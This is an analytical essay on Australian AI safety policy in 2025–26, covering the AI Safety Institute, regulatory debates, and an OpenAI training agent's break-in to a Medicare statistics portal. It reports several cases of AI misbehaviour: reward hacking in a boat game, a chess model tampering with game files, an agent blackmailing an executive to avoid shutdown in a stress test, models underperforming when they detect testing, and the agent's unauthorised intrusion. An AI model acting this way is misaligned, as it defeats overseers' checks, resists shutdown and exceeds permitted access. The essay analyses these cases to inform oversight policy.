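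CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. It is about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and focuses on how humans can oversee capable systems and verify their work at scale. An official can check one AI-drafted welfare decision against the file, but not a million of them. Checking is harder when the subject requires expertise the official lacks. If a second AI system does the checking, someone has to establish that it is reliable. In July, Charlton expected results later in 2026.

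### The July warning

Charlton's speech to the AI Safety Forum was his fullest statement on the dangers of AI. He said the central question was whether humans remain in control of what AI does. He repeated his argument that safety builds the trust an AI industry needs, then divided the government's work into "two horizons".

The near-term risks are everyday harms that existing kinds of law already address, such as a chatbot unsuitable for children, an unsafe medical device, intrusive surveillance of workers, or an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain. The more distant ones are frontier risks, including agents that act with little oversight, easier access to biological weapons, and chatbots that influence the beliefs of millions at once. Charlton argued that governments have to respond to frontier risks before the evidence is complete, because "by the time the evidence is undeniable"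 it may be too late. This is a strong reason to have an institute that looks ahead, but it is also a problem for relying on existing regulators, who mostly act on harms they can already demonstrate.

Charlton ranked misalignment above all other frontier risks. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. He gave three examples from the past decade.

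In 2016, he said, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever, crashing and catching fire, and outscore human players without completing the race. This kind of training makes whatever earns reward more likely. If a full race earned 1,000 points in two minutes and circling earned 1,200 in the same time, the system would learn to circle. The example shows that a system can score well on a measure of success without doing what people want. It isn't evidence of deceit, since the program had no one to deceive. Designers who notice such a fault can change the reward.

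Charlton's second case, from 2025, is more worrying. Researchers asked advanced models to beat a powerful chess engine. One model that was losing reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces, so that its opponent resigned. Charlton said that it did this in dozens of games but didn't say how many it played, so the rate can't be worked out from his account. A system that could only submit legal moves couldn't have cheated this way, which suggests that limiting what agents can access is a useful protection even when their goals are wrong.

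The last example came from a stress test that an AI company published in mid-2025. An agent managing a fictional firm's email learned from the inbox that an executive was having an extramarital affair and planned to shut the agent down at five that afternoon. The agent resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton said that the simulation was deliberately engineered and that no one had observed such behaviour in the real world.

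The 96 per cent figure is the share of trials in which the model chose blackmail after the researchers had given it a motive and a secret to use. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often agents meet such situations. If one task in a million presented one, and the model behaved as it did in the test, a billion tasks would produce about 960 blackmail attempts. The figure doesn't show that office assistants are likely to blackmail their users, but a rare behaviour could still do serious damage once agents are widely used.

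Charlton later described all three as systems "doing what we said, rather than what we meant". This fits the boat and roughly fits the chess player, but it doesn't fit the blackmail, at least as he told it, because nobody had asked the agent to keep itself running. Clearer instructions might have stopped the cheating at chess, but they are a weaker defence against a system that acts on an aim its users never gave it.

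He was reassured that testers had caught each failure in the laboratory. But AI companies themselves published the boat and blackmail results, and the public can't know about failures that companies don't disclose. Tests can also be misleading, and Weatherall pointed to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. An institute that relies on companies' consent faces both problems.

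Charlton ended his account of misalignment by comparing AI to aviation. He said that "we do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification" and that unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure. The institute he defended in the same speech can't certify an AI system or keep one out of a power grid, whereas an aviation regulator can ground a plane.

### What others wanted from it

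The announcement in November 2025 pleased most of the people who had campaigned for an institute. Greg Sadler of the advocacy group Australians for AI Safety told Information Age that a "world-leading" institute would help prevent serious risks. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, said the announcement did not make up for "Labor's dithering".

Researchers at the University of Queensland wanted the institute to concentrate on frontier AI. Alexander Saeri said it would need a matching mission and money for the computing power to examine the most advanced systems. Michael Noetel called the institute "an excellent move" but said its leader should have "credibility in Silicon Valley" and be able to negotiate with companies for access. Those qualities are a practical requirement when access depends on the companies' consent. Conroy's experience is mainly in defence, government and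 universities. The department responded by calling her a "global expert in responsible AI". The recruits from DeepMind and the British institute may supply some of what Noetel asked for.

The government didn't accept the narrower mission. Conroy told the July forum that the institute would work on immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, as well as frontier risks. Doing both makes sense because Australians already suffer from scams and deepfakes, but it spreads $7.5 million a year thinly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had greeted the announcement with "Bravo!", but by May he was saying that the institute's big challenge would be to give "meaningful support and advice" with the funding it had.

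ATSE, the national academy of engineers and technologists, welcomed the institute in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), a week after recommending that one be created. The academy also wanted regional computing centres, a supply of trained AI specialists and AI training for the whole population. Charlton has partly met the request for training by pointing to a national consultation on AI skills.

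Unions hoped the institute would bring enforcement. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025) quotes Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, who welcomed a capability "to hold developers accountable". He also called the institute a tool for regulators, which is a more accurate description. Charlton said in July that the government would strengthen existing laws where necessary with "new powers and tougher enforcement", so any accountability would come through those laws.

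Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, accepted Charlton's warning but thought it called for more than he had offered. She proposed a digital duty of care law to help address online harms, along with action for people who lack digital access. She also reported strong support at the forum for a much larger institute budget, and noted that OpenAI alone had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, also wanted much better funding for the institute. The government changed its position on powers in November, when it proposed a dedicated regulator.

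## Existing law or new AI rules

The government proposed binding duties for AI companies in November 2026, returning to an idea it had dropped a year earlier. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and quoted Husic saying that Australians "want stronger protections on AI". It also published a voluntary standard that companies could follow in the meantime.

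In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the Commission preferred to rely on existing technology-neutral laws because new mandatory rules could discourage innovation. Technology-neutral laws apply to conduct whatever tool someone uses, so a shop that misleads a customer breaks consumer law whether it does so through a salesperson or a chatbot.

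The National AI Plan of December 2025 took a similar position. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, keeps established laws as the foundation and adopts the whole-of-government approach, with regulators reporting any gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute. The plan cites a Treasury review which found that people who buy AI products have the same consumer protections as people who buy anything else. It leaves room for new laws, promising that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

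Charlton's formal role in the *National AI Plan* was to announce it jointly with Ayres, the senior minister. Charlton said the plan would attract investment and address "the real risks faced by everyday Australians". Their release doesn't show who decided to drop the guardrails, but Charlton gave the fullest defence of that decision in 2026.

### Charlton's case against an AI authority

Charlton gave two reasons in his speech to the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre in Sydney. One was that a central authority would make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loans, and the AI turns down women more often than men with the same finances. The financial regulator already supervises the bank, and the human rights commission handles discrimination. If parliament adds an AI authority, all three may investigate the bank, or the two existing bodies may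 leave the case to the new one because an algorithm was involved. Charlton called these risks duplication and abdication. Abdication seems worse, since the case would end up with the body that knows least about lending.

In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, a talk to the Tech Policy Design Institute, Charlton described AI as "a horizontal embedded in every single part of our economy". He does not see it as a separate industry that one agency can watch. He has also compared AI to electricity, which supports his view because no country has a single regulator for everything that runs on electricity. Such a body would have to understand hospitals, trains and kitchens.

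His other reason, which he had also raised when announcing the institute, was that AI changes quickly. He said a single AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed". For example, a law drafted in 2023 with chatbots in mind might have regulated what a system tells its users but done little about an agent that breaks into a website.

This second reason is weaker than the first. Detailed rules date quickly, but Charlton's own approach relies on general duties, which often don't. The consumer and discrimination laws he cites are older than today's AI and still apply because parliament wrote them in general terms, and it could write an AI law the same way.

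Charlton never ruled out new laws altogether. He told the Human Technology Institute why there had been no omnibus AI legislation "up to this point". He told the Tech Policy Design Institute that the government would legislate against specific risks, as it had on child safety. When the government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, he said it would be key to finding areas for greater AI regulation, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

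The critics' best argument is that training a frontier model may fall outside every regulator's remit. The medical products regulator covers a medical chatbot and the financial regulator covers a lending model, but training a frontier model is neither medicine nor banking. The company that trains it may have no Australian supervisor until the model causes harm in a regulated field, and by then several regulators may each see only a small part of the problem. Middleton reported a related complaint from the technology sector, which found the government's policy incoherent.

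### The change of course in July

Prime Minister Albanese accepted part of this criticism on 15 July 2026 in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. He said the response so far had naturally been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" because AI touched the work of every minister. Charlton had drawn on the same fact to argue that each agency should look after its own field, but Albanese concluded that somebody had to coordinate them, as governments had done for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

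The binding rules Albanese promised for data centres would be part of a wider set of Australian Standards for AI, which he wanted to be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He also set up an Office of AI in his own department, effective that day, to work with Ayres and Charlton on coordinating the design of the standards. Charlton therefore kept a role in the design, but coordination went to the prime minister's department instead of the industry department, where he works. Albanese also promised close consultation with industry. Charlton was already in those discussions and had heard developers' complaints about the data centre expectations.

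Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change, and the law firm White & Case called it a reversal. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), called it a "course correction", which is more accurate. Albanese described firm rules only for data centres and for artists' control over the use of their work to train AI. He announced no safety duties for the companies that build models. He also said the government didn't want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" because that could drive investment away, a view consistent with Charlton's.

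Safety policy still ran through existing ministers. On 20 July Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work, with Charlton among the six signatories:

| Priority | Minister in charge |
|---|---|
| A digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design against harm | Communications |
| Further reform of privacy law | Attorney-General |
| AI safety at work | Employment |
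| Consumer risks, such as shops that use personal data to set each customer's price | Assistant Minister for Competition |
| Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General |

This is Charlton's whole-of-government approach in practice, and it has produced at least one bill. By November, after the House of Representatives amended the bill, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee had examined the duty of care in its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

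Academic commentators wanted more. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the five priorities formed a coherent plan. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, called the July standards and the new office "a good starting point" and asked for more leadership on misinformation, unsafe health apps and public security. None of the five priorities covered what a company's model might do during training.

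### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI model in training had already breached a government system, although nobody in the government knew it yet. In June OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

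The direct damage was small. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data consisted of totals that the government had since published. But this happened on a real government website, not in a laboratory test. The agent had a legitimate task and pursued it in a way its makers hadn't intended. Charlton warned about this kind of failure in July, without knowing that one had just happened in Australia.

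The notice to government was slow, and emails tabled in parliament in November show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

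OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the first stage may have been a little shorter and the second longer. The company found it while reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It then wrote to a general inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The AI Safety Institute, which exists to spot this kind of risk, was one of the bodies that heard only after nine days.

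### Six duties and a regulator

The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Parliament's AI committee, appointed by both houses in August, sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts to work inside the leading companies and report what they found. It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to be required to give security agencies early access to them. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter of advice before it was sent.

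On 10 November Albanese proposed six frontier duties. Companies that build the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. report incidents to the government quickly
4. allow independent evaluations of their models
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
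6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties and work with the AI Safety Institute. This is still a proposal, and EconoTimes noted that the government had given no penalty amounts, compliance cost estimate or date for introducing the law. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the duties would go into the bill containing the data centre and copyright rules, a bill Albanese wants in parliament in early 2027. Until parliament passes it, AI companies have no legal duties beyond those they had in June.

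Separately, Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Some only ask the government to consider a measure, such as criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, so accepting them does not commit him to adopting those measures.

OpenAI said it would help the government draft the legislation. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting. OpenAI's support is encouraging, though a company in its position had little to gain by objecting. The harder arguments will be about deadlines and how much outsiders may inspect. Marles defended outside assessment in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), saying, "There needs to be greater risk management of AI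 capabilities".

Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted companies to train models in Australia and named copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Her claim seems a little too strong, because a regulator can also penalise companies that sell services in Australia but train their models elsewhere. However, the regulator will find it easier to inspect data centres in Australia than those overseas.

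The committee delivered its final report by 24 November, ahead of its 30 November deadline. Its recommendations, none of which is law, number more than 40 and include an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and payment for creators whose work trains models, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also backed training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

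### Which gaps the breach exposed

Australian law prohibited what the agent did even without an AI Act, because unauthorised access to a computer system was already an offence, whether by a person or an AI. Charlton's reliance on existing law holds up if the only question is whether the act was illegal.

It is less clear who should be punished. Computer crimes generally require a person who meant to get in, and an AI agent isn't a person. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in for weeks. Perhaps for this reason, the rapid review suggested looking at a "failure to prevent" offence. A prosecutor would have to prove that a company did too little to stop the crime, but not that it wanted the crime to happen. Parliament could create this offence by amending the criminal law, without setting up a new regulator.

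Reporting was the clearest gap. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold, but this incident involved no personal information, and the agency, not OpenAI, held the files. A rule requiring companies to report known incidents within 72 hours would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. The first duty, on security controls during development, matters more for that period if the controls include monitoring what agents do.

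The government was responsible for the last nine days. A regulator would help if it gave companies one well-known place to report, with someone always on duty, but the government could set that up without legislation. An AI law would not fix a weak website either. The committee's letter sensibly asked for an immediate review of the protections on government data.

The other gap was independent evaluation, since no Australian body could insist on examining the model. The model was a prototype in training, so an evaluation just before public release would have been too late to prevent the breach. The proposal doesn't set when evaluations would happen, and the committee's idea of placing experts inside companies would better address this problem. The duties also wouldn't cover a foreign developer with no business in Australia, even though its agents could reach an Australian website just as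 easily.

### Whether the regulator contradicts Charlton

Whether Charlton's position still holds depends on whether one considers his stated policy or his reasons for it. He told the Tech Policy Design Institute that "our approach is not to create an AI regulator", but the government now intends to create one, so that statement no longer describes its policy.

Charlton's main objection was to an authority that would "play in the space of every regulator". That objection mostly doesn't apply to the proposed body, which would supervise a small number of companies that develop frontier AI and leave banks, hospitals and schools to their present regulators. It would duplicate little, because no existing agency oversees how those companies train and secure their models. Similarly, one agency can't regulate every use of electricity, but governments still have specific rules for power stations.

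The sixth duty, which requires companies to follow updated standards, also partly addresses his worry that laws will become outdated. But parliament would let whoever writes the standards decide much of what the law requires, so companies can't know in advance what they will have to do.

Once Australia has an AI safety regulator, existing regulators could still leave their own responsibilities to it. A health official with a complaint about a chatbot built on a frontier model, for example, may be tempted to forward it to the new regulator. The bill should say which body acts first when a frontier model causes harm in a field that already has a regulator.

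How the change came about is more awkward for Charlton than the change itself. Under his approach, regulators and the institute were supposed to find gaps in the law and bring them to ministers. Instead, a company found this problem in its own records, and the institute heard about it late. The institute had been open for less than three weeks when the breach happened, so this is weak evidence about how well its staff do their jobs. But it could not have found the gap by testing released models, and it had no right to see unreleased ones.

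Charlton had also told the Human Technology Institute that the deeper risk in AI policy was "moving unpredictably", including from a light touch to over-correction. Investors who read the National AI Plan in December 2025 saw the government promise mandatory standards seven months later and a regulator four months after that. Six fairly general duties, which OpenAI offered to help draft, don't look like an over-correction, but they were hard to predict from what Charlton was saying earlier in the year.

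Charlton appears to have said nothing in public about the November regulator. His latest known remarks on the new framework are from August, when he told Middleton that the government wanted "to learn the lessons of previous technology waves". The government didn't yet know about the breach, and the framework he was defending had no regulator for frontier AI. Ministers have to support the government's decisions in public, so even an endorsement wouldn't show whether he had changed his mind.
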